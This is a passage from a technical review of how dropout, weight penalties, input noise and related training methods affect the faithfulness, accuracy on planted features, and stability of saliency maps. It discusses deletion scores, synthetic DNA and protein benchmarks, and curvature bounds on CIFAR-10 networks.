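### Accuracy, random maps and other complications

Regularisation also affected accuracy differently on each dataset. On FordA, accuracy stayed fairly stable, except that L1 at 0.05 left the network no better than guessing between the two classes, so it had learned nothing for a saliency map to explain. On FordB, accuracy tended to fall as regularisation grew stronger. On NATOPS, dropout reliably improved accuracy, while the larger L1 and L2 penalties gave less stable gains.

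Lower accuracy usually came with lower TI, so part of the decline in TI under heavy regularisation may reflect worse networks. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring higher TI, perhaps, Löffler and colleagues suggest, because they perturbed only 20% of the input. The comparison on FordA is the least confounded by accuracy, because the accuracies were close but the faithfulness scores were not. Even there, either the maps or the networks could have caused the difference.

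The scores also lack a clear baseline. Random maps scored 0.57 on TI for a temporal convolutional network on FordB, which the researchers call relatively high and leave to future work. That network wasn't one of the regularised ones, so its score can't be subtracted from theirs, but it does show that replacing arbitrary points can disrupt a prediction considerably. If one regulariser makes a network more fragile to any replacement, the network's TI will rise whether the maps are good or bad. A fair comparison would need a random-map score for every trained network.

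Löffler and colleagues also had doubts about TS. When they compared explanation methods, TS scores on FordA and NATOPS were low and varied little, which suggested that the important points in those datasets do not form clusters, so they preferred TI. The gains from L1 and L2 are on TS, and two of the datasets involved are FordA and NATOPS, for which they thought TS unsuitable.

The average over the nine methods is also harder to interpret because three of them (guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP) did poorly on the parameter-randomisation check. Their maps responded only weakly to what training had changed. Löffler and colleagues advise users to confirm that a method is faithful and passes this check before considering other qualities of its maps.

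The proposed explanation for L2 is also doubtful in this architecture. Every block contains batch normalisation, so an L2 penalty on the convolution weights doesn't directly even out the importance of features. The penalty may instead act by changing the effective learning rate, and the study reports no run with that rate matched.

### Why a deletion score also measures the network

Even with many seeds and equal accuracy, a deletion test can give different scores to two perfect saliency maps. For example, two linear models with weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both output 2 at the input (1, 1), and the gradient explains each model exactly. Removing the top-ranked input lowers the first model's output from 2 to 0 but the second's only from 2 to 1. The first model scores twice as high because its output depends on only one input.

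Regularisation can produce this difference. In the earlier example with two copies of an input, L1 could put a weight of 1.75 on one copy, while L2 put 0.8 on each. Removing the top input then eliminates the L1 model's whole prediction but only half of the L2 model's. The gradient was exact in both models, but an experimenter who looked only at the deletion score would conclude that L1 had made it more faithful.

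Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) made the same point in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models, each with four inputs. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Edin and colleagues scored the exact attributions of both on comprehensiveness, the average fall in output as features are removed from most to least important. The falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 for the second, which average 0.90. Comprehensiveness is essentially TI with the starting probability added back, so TI has the same problem. Relying on few features may well be a good property in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately.

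Interactions between inputs also change the best possible score. In two other models from the same paper, four binary inputs again produce an output of 1. One model adds 0.7 if the first two inputs are both present and 0.3 if the other two are. Removing one input from a pair cancels that pair's contribution, and the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.925. The other model needs only one input from each pair, so the first removal has no effect, and the best possible score is 0.6. A model without interactions that gave each input half of its pair's contribution would reach 0.725. Dropout weakens interactions, so it could lower or raise the best possible score, depending on which kind it weakens.

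To correct for this, Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for very short inputs. For longer texts, the researchers use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. When it kept five orders, the search took about a minute for a hundred-word input to a language model with 110 million parameters.

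The correction matters in real networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, the average upper limit was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across five text datasets, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 to 0.93 for ranking models and 0.81 to 0.99 for ranking explanation methods within a model. A raw deletion score is therefore fairly safe for choosing between LIME and SmoothGrad on one network, but not for choosing between two networks. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when the networks differ only in their random seed, and found eleven earlier studies that compared raw scores across models.

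Normalised scores are less reliable when a penalty pushes weights towards equality, which matters particularly for L2. The gap between the highest and lowest possible scores narrows, and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the raw score. In the model with weights (1, 1), every order of removal gives the same result, so the gap is zero and the normalised score is undefined. In the four-input linear example, the gap is 0.25 for the evenly weighted model and 0.55 for the concentrated one.

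Normalisation does not always remove the differences between models. On longer reviews, the best explanation method still scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another, so training may well affect how faithfully standard methods explain a network. We can't tell from Löffler and colleagues' raw scores whether it did in their experiment. They do acknowledge that TS rose on the Ford datasets partly because the network concentrated on fewer features under L1.

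In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) found that two transformers with nearly equal accuracy had very different faithfulness scores. They masked words in order of importance until the predicted class changed, and the score was higher when this took fewer words. On comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90.3 and 90.7, but faithfulness scores of 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed during masking for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. RoBERTa's low score may reflect sensible behaviour, since about nine in ten comments in the dataset were harmless, and a harmless comment rarely becomes toxic when it loses words.

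Dividing scores by the network's confidence can even reverse the result of a comparison. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined vision transformers after pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, and tested their saliency maps by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance. In pruned models recovered by distillation, which trains them to imitate another model, the maps' advantage over random ones rose by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed, but the scores divided by confidence fell relative to the original model. Pruning is not an L1 penalty, but both leave networks with many zero weights, and a comparison of L1-trained transformers would involve the same choice of whether to divide by confidence.

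### Training on masked inputs

Even with normalisation by the limits, a prediction in a removal test may still fall because the altered input is unusual rather than because the removed part mattered.

Inputs with parts removed are unfamiliar to the network, which can mislead a test of saliency maps. In some of their experiments in *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that this misled a test badly enough to rank random maps above good ones. One remedy, Remove and Retrain, trains a new network on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed. This makes such inputs familiar, but the position of the gaps can reveal the class, and the new network is not the one whose explanation is being tested.

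Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and remove no more than the largest fraction used in fine-tuning during the test. The gaps are random, so they contain no information about the explanation. To check the method, they took good explanations of images, text and time series and degraded them in controlled steps, so the correct ranking was known. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did. The score still describes the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different features from the original network.

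A 2026 definition of faithfulness separates the two problems. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input, such as the removal of a word, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires the change to be of a kind that the model was trained on or explicitly regularised for. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the model's output and $\hat\Delta$ the change that the attribution predicts, agreement means

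$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

for a chosen tolerance ξ.

The two linear models score equally well on agreement between the change the map predicts and the actual change in output. For weights of (2, 0), the map predicts that removing the first input will lower the output by 2, and it does. For (1, 1), the map correctly predicts a fall of 1. The error is zero in both cases, although the first fall is twice as large. Comparing regularisers by prediction error would therefore not automatically favour a network that concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

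Validity is harder to satisfy. If the two inputs are thermometers that always agree, ordinary training never includes a case in which one reading is missing and the other is normal. A linear model's output for such a case is still predictable, but a deep network's could be almost anything. Input dropout adds such cases to the training data, while L1 and L2 penalties do not. Dropout may therefore make the removal test itself more meaningful, regardless of whether the weights are sparse or evenly spread.

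The match is not exact, though. With the usual rescaling, input dropout at a rate of 0.5 turns the readings (1, 1) into (0, 2) when it drops the first, while a deletion test uses (0, 1). Dropout on hidden units does not create gaps in the input. Löffler and colleagues do not say where in their network they applied dropout, so it is unclear whether their dropout networks were trained on incomplete series. If they were, the study compared networks trained with missing values to networks trained without them.

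Masked training can also lower a deletion score by making the network more robust to missing inputs. Such a network may keep its prediction after random points are removed, while an ordinary network's prediction collapses. Faithfulness should therefore be judged by whether removing the points that the map ranks highest does more damage than removing random ones.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) built the method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* on this comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 text classification datasets. In each batch, they left half the examples intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. This did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text, but training took about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets.

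The benefit was clearest when they masked every word. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. Models met this standard after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning. According to a statistical test on the models' internal activations, masked inputs were consistently typical of the training data only after masked fine-tuning.

With such a model, an explanation counts as faithful only if masking its top-ranked words lowers performance more than masking random words does. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the area between the two performance curves was 12.2% for the gradient and 51.6% for a method that masks one word at a time and records the effect. It was −3.7% for signed gradient times input, which is worse than random. The masking method may have an advantage because the test also masks words.

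These results do not show how much masked training improves faithfulness. The researchers did not compare their models with ordinarily fine-tuned ones on this measure, which would be invalid for models not fine-tuned on masked inputs. Masked training certainly made faithfulness easier to measure in RoBERTa. It probably also helps explanation methods that work by removing words, since the model has been fine-tuned on similar inputs. It is less certain whether masked training makes gradient maps more faithful.

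The 2026 work uses masking throughout training rather than only in fine-tuning. Its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct randomly masked text, so it is trained on inputs where a mask stands in for a missing word. This meets the validity condition for removing words but does not guarantee that saliency scores agree with the effects of removal. Scores obtained by masking one word at a time predict the effect of each single removal by definition, but they can fail to predict the effect of removing several words that interact.

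### Evidence beyond time series

No published study appears to have repeated Löffler and colleagues' comparison on images, text or transformers. The closest independent test is *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers dropout and weight decay but not L1. It studied graph attention networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes using learned attention weights. Shin, Li and colleagues scored each connection by following the attention weights along all the paths through which it can influence a prediction.

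In one study on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, varying weight decay from 0 to 0.01 or the drop rate from 0 to 0.8 did not fundamentally change faithfulness. The choice of attribution method mattered far more. In the study's main tests on Cora, its proposed method had an average faithfulness score of 0.78 for a two-layer network, while averaging the attention weights across layers gave 0.05.

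The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the large differences in the time-series study. Shin and colleagues mostly correlated the attribution scores with the change in the model's output when they weakened each connection. A correlation does not rise merely because every change is larger, so it measures something closer to agreement than to the size of a fall. Some of the differences Löffler and colleagues found would plausibly shrink under a similar measure. However, the graph result comes from one dataset and one kind of attribution, and the studies also differ in architecture and task.

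Research on images has mostly addressed other questions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines how training affects the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of gradient-based maps, but it varies adversarial training and the smoothing of internal feature maps, not dropout or weight penalties. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) does vary weight decay, in convolutional networks for handwritten digits and photographs, but it measures robustness to perturbation, so those experiments do not provide the missing replication.

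## Do regularised networks point to the right features when these are known?

Deletion scores depend partly on how a network responds to missing inputs. Synthetic data allow every network to be judged by the same standard, because the experimenter plants the features that determine the label and then checks whether an attribution identifies them. In the most direct such test, from 2023, dropout and weight decay improved plain gradient maps only a little, while adding noise to the training inputs improved them greatly. Test accuracy was a poor predictor of map quality.

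Much of this work uses regulatory DNA, the stretches that control when genes are active. A sequence motif is a short pattern of DNA letters that a particular protein tends to bind, with some variation between copies. Experimenters score a saliency map by comparing its values at the planted motifs with its values elsewhere in the sequence.

### Accuracy and saliency in synthetic DNA

Peter Koo's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reported an apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019). On synthetic DNA, deeper networks predicted better but gave less interpretable attributions. Regularisation, random noise in the data and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause the largest error) all improved interpretability, especially with small datasets.

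*Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) then compared regularisation techniques on synthetic regulatory DNA. Better test performance again did not imply better saliency maps, but this time there was no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisation gave high accuracy and good maps, with results similar to those of manifold mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, at the input or in a hidden layer, and their labels in the same proportion. The two studies need not conflict, because the 2019 trade-off came from changing the network's depth, not its regularisation.

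All three authors also worked on *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022), which reports a larger comparison in detail. The data were 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained at least three motifs from a core set of five, and negative sequences contained motifs from a larger set that also included 50 others. The researchers trained 390 networks, each with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They kept the 327 with an AUROC of at least 0.97, meaning that each scored a random positive sequence above a random negative one at least 97% of the time.

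They scored the saliency maps by a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{average attribution at planted motif positions}}{\text{average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere}}$$

If the motif letters average 0.4 and the ten strongest false peaks average 0.2, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means that these false peaks are higher on average than the motif letters. The table gives the average ratio for each kind of training, with and without batch normalisation (BN). The first layer used either rectifiers or an exponential function.

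| Training | Exponential, BN | Exponential, no BN | Rectifier, BN | Rectifier, no BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.45 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Input noise | 2.98 | 2.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Noise in a random layer | 2.79 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Input mixup | 2.46 | 1.93 | 1.57 | 0.75 |
| Manifold mixup | 2.06 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 2.04 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.57 |
| Adversarial training | – | 1.15 | – | 0.47 |

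Accuracy barely predicted the quality of the maps. Two of the groups trained with input noise had AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.982, but ratios of 2.98 and 0.94. The exponential first layer gave a better ratio than the rectifier in all 13 available comparisons, and the difference was usually larger than the effect of any regulariser.

Even with "standard" training, the networks had dropout by default, at a rate of 0.1 after each convolutional layer and 0.5 in the fully connected layer. The table therefore shows the effect of adding each technique to dropout, not the effect of dropout itself. It also doesn't cover L1 or ordinary L2 penalties. Some averages are fragile because they come from few networks. For example, only four networks with standard training, rectifiers and batch normalisation passed the accuracy filter.

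Manifold mixup scored below standard training in every column, so it is a modest benchmark for Labelson and colleagues' conventional regularisers to match. *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that networks trained on images with modern mixing techniques had worse saliency maps.

The spectral-norm penalty is the most similar to L2 in the table. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of all the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The spectral penalty uses only the largest singular value. Without batch normalisation, it doubled the ratio for rectifier networks and slightly raised it for exponential ones, but it lowered the ratio for both when they used batch normalisation. This fits van Laarhoven's argument that penalising the size of normalised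 weights does not simplify the function, although four group averages are weak evidence.

Adversarial training reduced the ratio in both settings, which contradicts the group's earlier work, where Koo and colleagues listed it among the methods that improved interpretability. Koo Lab's research summary, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Regulatory Genomics*, also describes robustly trained models as generally more interpretable.

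### Can consistency stand in for the planted answer?

Nobody knows the correct map for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues instead measured how consistent one network's maps are across sequences, which is different from consistency across retraining. Their first measure takes the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each map and compares the frequencies of six-letter words there with those in the sequences as a whole. If the network keeps highlighting the same motifs, a few words will be unusually common in those positions. The second measure uses the pattern of attribution scores over three neighbouring letters instead of the letters themselves.

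The researchers report that both measures broadly follow the signal-to-noise ratio. In their published group averages, however, much of the agreement for the second measure comes from the difference between exponential and rectifier first layers. Every exponential group scores above every rectifier group. The rank correlation between this measure and the ratio is about 0.45 among the 13 exponential groups and about zero among the 13 rectifier groups. This measure would therefore be a weak basis for choosing a regulariser for a rectifier network.

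Majdandzic and colleagues also warn that a network that learns a few motifs well can score higher than one that learns many. A penalty that made a network ignore some real motifs could therefore appear to improve its explanations.

### A direct test of dropout and weight decay

*Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful* (Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained with dropout or weight decay to networks trained with neither. The networks classified artificial proteins, each a chain of 40 amino acids. In the "helix" task, a sequence was positive if it contained an unbroken run of at least six amino acids from a set of six types. Sequences in both classes contained a distractor, a stretch of six amino acids in which those types alternated with others. Two further tasks, "turn" and "sheet", used different sets of amino acids.

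The main network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with any dropout applied in the fully connected layers. The researchers tried dropout rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1. For each regulariser, they kept the strongest setting that still gave perfect test accuracy. They also required that accuracy stay the same when they removed the distractor, so that an attribution to the distractor would count as an error.

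The measure was precision, the share of the k highest-scoring positions that lie in the planted run, where k is the number of positions in the run. The entries below are averages over five networks and 50 test sequences, in the order helix, turn, sheet.

| Training | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.83 |
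| Dropout | 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.86, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Weight decay | 0.45, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Input noise (low) | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |

For a run of six, random scores would reach a precision of 0.15, and a map that highlighted the run and the distractor equally would reach 0.5. The unregularised gradient came close to 0.5. Weight decay raised precision slightly, dropout lowered it, and input noise nearly doubled it. Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps of networks trained with noise no longer gave the distractor high scores.

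They concluded that dropout and weight decay brought no meaningful benefit. In their own table, however, both regularisers roughly doubled SmoothGrad's precision on the helix task. This may be due to chance in a few training runs, because the effect did not appear on the other two tasks and the table does not show how much precision varied across the five networks. Other figures also warrant caution, since the rows for low and medium noise are identical except for one entry, and elsewhere the paper gives precisions of only 0.12 and 0.09 for the unregularised gradient and SmoothGrad.

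Changing the attribution method helped far more than adding dropout or weight decay. Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.81 under every kind of training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses a baseline.

The gradient's low score may partly reflect how the experiment defined importance rather than real errors. Changing a few amino acids in the distractor would turn it into a qualifying run. A gradient can pick up sensitivity to such changes, but the experiment counted only sensitivity to removal.

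The near-perfect scores for adversarial training agree with earlier work on images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks may fail badly to highlight the features that distinguish the classes. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the same study found faithful gradients in adversarially trained networks. The low ratios in the DNA experiment could have several causes. Majdandzic and colleagues trained only on altered inputs from the 21st pass through the data onwards, their motifs varied from copy to copy, and their ratio is sensitive to a few strong false peaks that might not affect precision.

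### Why input noise can do more than weight decay

Networks usually receive each DNA letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The four always add up to 1. If f is a network's output, then

$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$$

gives the same output as f for every possible DNA sequence, whatever the value of c. But all four gradients at that position differ by c. Two networks can therefore agree on every prediction and still have different saliency maps. Majdandzic and colleagues remove this arbitrary part in their second consistency measure by making the four scores at each position add up to zero.

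In a linear model, an L2 penalty removes the component shared by all four weights during training. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 2. Subtracting 2.25 from each and adding 2.25 to the model's offset leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the sum of squares from 21 to 0.75. The new weights are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. In a deep network, the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove the shared component, because penalising the weights controls the input gradients only indirectly.

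Noise acts on the gradients more directly. With squared error, small random noise of variance σ² on each input adds approximately

$$\sigma^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

to the average loss, provided that f is close to linear over the range of the noise. In a linear model the gradients are the weights, so this is simply an L2 penalty. In a deep network, it penalises the values shown in the saliency map. Noise might also turn the code for A from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.05), which adds up to 0.85. If c is 2, the extra term then changes the output by −0.3, and training has a reason to remove it. This probably explains part of the advantage of noise in both experiments, although neither tested the mechanism.

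### When the network is responsible for a low score

Even a perfectly faithful attribution gets a low score if the network is not sensitive to each planted feature, which can easily happen in the DNA task. A positive sequence needs three core motifs but may contain five. Removing any one of the five leaves four, so a network that has learned the exact rule still gives the same answer. An attribution based on single removals would correctly give every motif a score of zero, but would fail completely on ground-truth recovery. A particular six-letter motif also appears by chance in about one in 21 random sequences of 200 letters, and a network's response to it will look like a false positive.

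Regularisation can cause a mismatch between the planted features and those a network uses. If the two identical inputs from the earlier linear example were both planted features, the gradient would recover both in the L2 model but possibly only one in the L1 model. Regularisers that spread reliance over every planted feature therefore score better on ground-truth recovery, while those that concentrate it score better on deletion tests.

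Adebayo and colleagues' checks reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Perfect accuracy does not prove that a network uses the whole run of six amino acids. If the distractor never has two of the relevant types side by side, a network could solve the task by looking for any adjacent pair of them. The AUROC threshold in the DNA study is a weaker check because it allows some errors and does not test which letters the network uses. When training directly rewards attributions for falling in the right place, the reverse mistake is also possible, which is to assume that well-placed attributions show what the network uses. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against this in its title.

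Results on simple synthetic data may not carry over to real DNA either. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022) modelled its sequences on real experiments and found that a method based on Grad-CAM, which had reportedly done well on simpler data, did poorly. Adebayo and colleagues used real data on 36,000 antibody variants. Unregularised networks gave high gradient scores to meaningless gap symbols, while networks trained with noise did not. The comparison did not include dropout or weight decay.

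Later genomic benchmarks still examine attribution itself. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, from December 2025, covers the recall, precision and variability of attributions in networks that estimate disease risk from genetic variants. Researchers could also use such a benchmark to compare regularisers by keeping the attribution method fixed, varying the dropout rate and penalty strength, and checking which planted features each network used.

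## Do explanations change less when the input is slightly perturbed?

Even a saliency map that highlights the right features in one photograph is of little use if barely visible noise changes what it highlights. Weight decay can make maps more stable. In a 2020 experiment on small photographs, it raised the correlation between gradient maps of the original and noisy images from 0.32 to 0.62, with almost no change in accuracy. A higher learning rate can also make maps more stable, so some weight-decay results are harder to interpret. The main studies of this kind of stability did not test dropout or L1.

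Deliberate tampering, as well as noise, can change an explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that its explanation map matches an arbitrary target, while the class scores stay almost the same. In credit scoring, an applicant could use such a change to make a decision appear to rest on a forbidden characteristic.

### From curvature to a limit on the map

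For a gradient map, the rate of change depends on input curvature. The input Hessian H contains the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ of the network's score f. If the input moves by a small step dx, the gradient changes by H dx. Adding up these changes along a path from the original input x to the perturbed input x′ gives the total change in the map:

$$\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)=\int_{x}^{x'}H\,dx$$

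The length of H dx is at most the length of dx times the Frobenius norm of H, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm never exceeds some value H\*, then

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le H^*\times\text{length of the path}$$

For $f=x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$ and the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is about 1.41. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1). This change of 0.1 is below the limit of 0.14, which is the Hessian norm times the distance moved. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input.

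### From weights to curvature

The next step is to relate curvature to the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=v\cdot\sigma(Wx)$, where σ is the activation function. Differentiating twice gives

$$H=W^\top\,\text{diag}\big(v_k\,\sigma''(z_k)\big)\,W,\qquad z=Wx$$

The first-layer weights W appear twice in the curvature and the output weights v once, so halving W cuts the largest possible curvature to a quarter, while halving v cuts it to half.

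Dombrowski and colleagues extended this to a fully connected network with L layers. If the first and second derivatives of the activation function never exceed $s_1$ and $s_2$ in size, then

$$\lVert H\rVert_F\le\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F\Big)s_1^{L+m-2}s_2$$

Each term in the sum accounts for the curvature from one layer's activation function. With three layers, the terms contain four, five and six factors of weight norms. Shrinking every norm by 10% therefore multiplies the terms by $0.9^4=0.66$, $0.9^5=0.59$ and $0.9^6=0.53$, so the whole bound falls to between 53% and 66% of its original size. This is the theoretical argument for using weight decay, which shrinks the weights, to make gradient maps steadier.

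A rectifier's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite $s_2$ exists and rectifiers need a separate proof. The gradient of a rectifier network is constant within regions of the input space and jumps at their boundaries. A second proof by Dombrowski and colleagues bounds the change in the map in terms of the number of boundaries crossed and the product of the layers' weight norms, so smaller weights lower this bound too.

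### A smaller map can be just as unsteady

Neither bound shows that the map's pattern becomes steadier. Scaling a rectifier's input by a positive number scales its output equally, so shrinking all the weights by 10% in a three-layer rectifier network without biases multiplies the output by about 0.73 for every input. Every gradient shrinks by the same factor and the boundaries between linear regions stay in place, so the map's pattern is as sensitive to perturbation as before.

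Suppose noise changed the gradient of such a network from (2, 1) to (1, 2), reversing the ranking of the two features. After the shrinkage, the same noise changes it from (1.46, 0.73) to (0.73, 1.46). The distance between the maps falls from 1.41 to 1.03, but the ranking still reverses. On a normalised colour scale, the maps look the same as they did before the shrinkage.

Smooth activation functions behave differently. Softplus is a rounded version of the rectifier:

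$$\text{sp}_\beta(z)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$$

A lower β rounds the corner more. Since $\text{sp}_\beta(cz)=c\,\text{sp}_{c\beta}(z)$, shrinking a unit's incoming weights by 10% has the same effect as shrinking its output by 10% and lowering β by 10%. Smaller weights can therefore smooth the function as well as rescale it.

Training with weight decay can also change the function a network learns, so its effect can go beyond shrinking the weights of a finished network. Experiments are needed to establish whether the resulting function's explanation maps change less when the input is slightly perturbed.

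### Weight decay on small photographs

Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The networks had no normalisation layers, so weight decay could directly affect the functions they computed. For each of the 10,000 test images, the researchers made a map by adding up the absolute gradients of the three colour channels at each pixel, then scaled it to sum to 1. They correlated each clean image's map with the map of its noisy version. The table shows the results for the rectifier networks, with noise given as a percentage of the input range.

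| λ | Accuracy | Correlation, 0.5% noise | Correlation, 1% noise | Correlation, 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.00005 | 86.4% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

These correlations show a change in the pattern of the maps, not just in their scale. The most accurate network, at λ = 0.0005, had steadier maps than the network without decay. Increasing λ tenfold to 0.005 made the maps steadier still but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Doubling λ to 0.01 lowered accuracy by almost five more points and barely improved the correlation. The researchers report that accuracy fell drastically when decay was stronger than 0.01.

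They trained only one network per setting, so the table does not show how much the correlations would vary between training runs. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance, however, because the correlations rose steadily at all three noise levels. Even at λ = 0.005, the maps were far from stable, since a correlation of 0.62 means the clean map accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the noisy one.

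The theoretical bound greatly exaggerates the effect of smaller weights. The researchers could estimate the Hessian for networks that used Softplus with β = 10. In these networks, raising λ from 0 to 0.005 reduced the average weight norm from 30.0 to 4.8 and the estimated Hessian norm from 504 to 9.5, about a 50-fold drop. If the weight norms of all six layers had fallen sixfold, every term of the bound would have fallen by a factor of at least 280,000. The bound correctly predicts that curvature will fall, but a practitioner could not use it to choose λ.

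### How much of the improvement comes from weight decay?

Dombrowski and colleagues also report a larger increase in correlation, from 0.32 to 0.73, for a network trained with weight decay, Softplus instead of rectifiers, and curvature minimisation. Curvature minimisation adds the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian, multiplied by a strength ζ, to the loss.

Calculating the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input pixel, which is too slow for training. The researchers instead drew a random vector u, calculated u · ∇f and differentiated the result with respect to the input. If the entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of this derivative equals the squared Hessian norm on average. With one random vector, the estimate of the norm was off by about 6%.

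Their results for individual networks make it possible to separate the contributions. All correlations below are for 2.5% noise.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifiers, no decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| Rectifiers, λ = 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10), λ = 0.0005 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, λ = 0.0005, curvature minimisation | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, no decay, curvature minimisation | 85.7% | 0.73 |

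With curvature minimisation at ζ = 0.000001, adding weight decay improved the network's accuracy by 2.5 points but did not make its gradient maps steadier, since the correlation was 0.73 with or without it. Raising λ to 0.005 with the same ζ lowered the correlation to 0.66. Weight decay is therefore useful for steadying gradient maps, but it may add little when something else already controls curvature.

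The Hessian norms may explain why. The Softplus network with weight decay (λ = 0.005) and no curvature minimisation had a Hessian norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. The network with curvature minimisation and no weight decay had a higher Hessian norm, 21.5, but also a higher correlation, 0.73. Weight decay probably shrinks both the gradient and its rate of change, so part of the fall in curvature is only a change of scale. This would also explain why strong decay weakened the effect of curvature minimisation. When the weights are small, the Hessian is already small in absolute terms, so the curvature term in the loss has less influence.

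Smoother activation functions can match the effect of strong weight decay on their own. A softplus network with β = 1 and no weight decay had a correlation of 0.61 and an accuracy of 85.6%, almost the same as the ReLU network with λ = 0.005.

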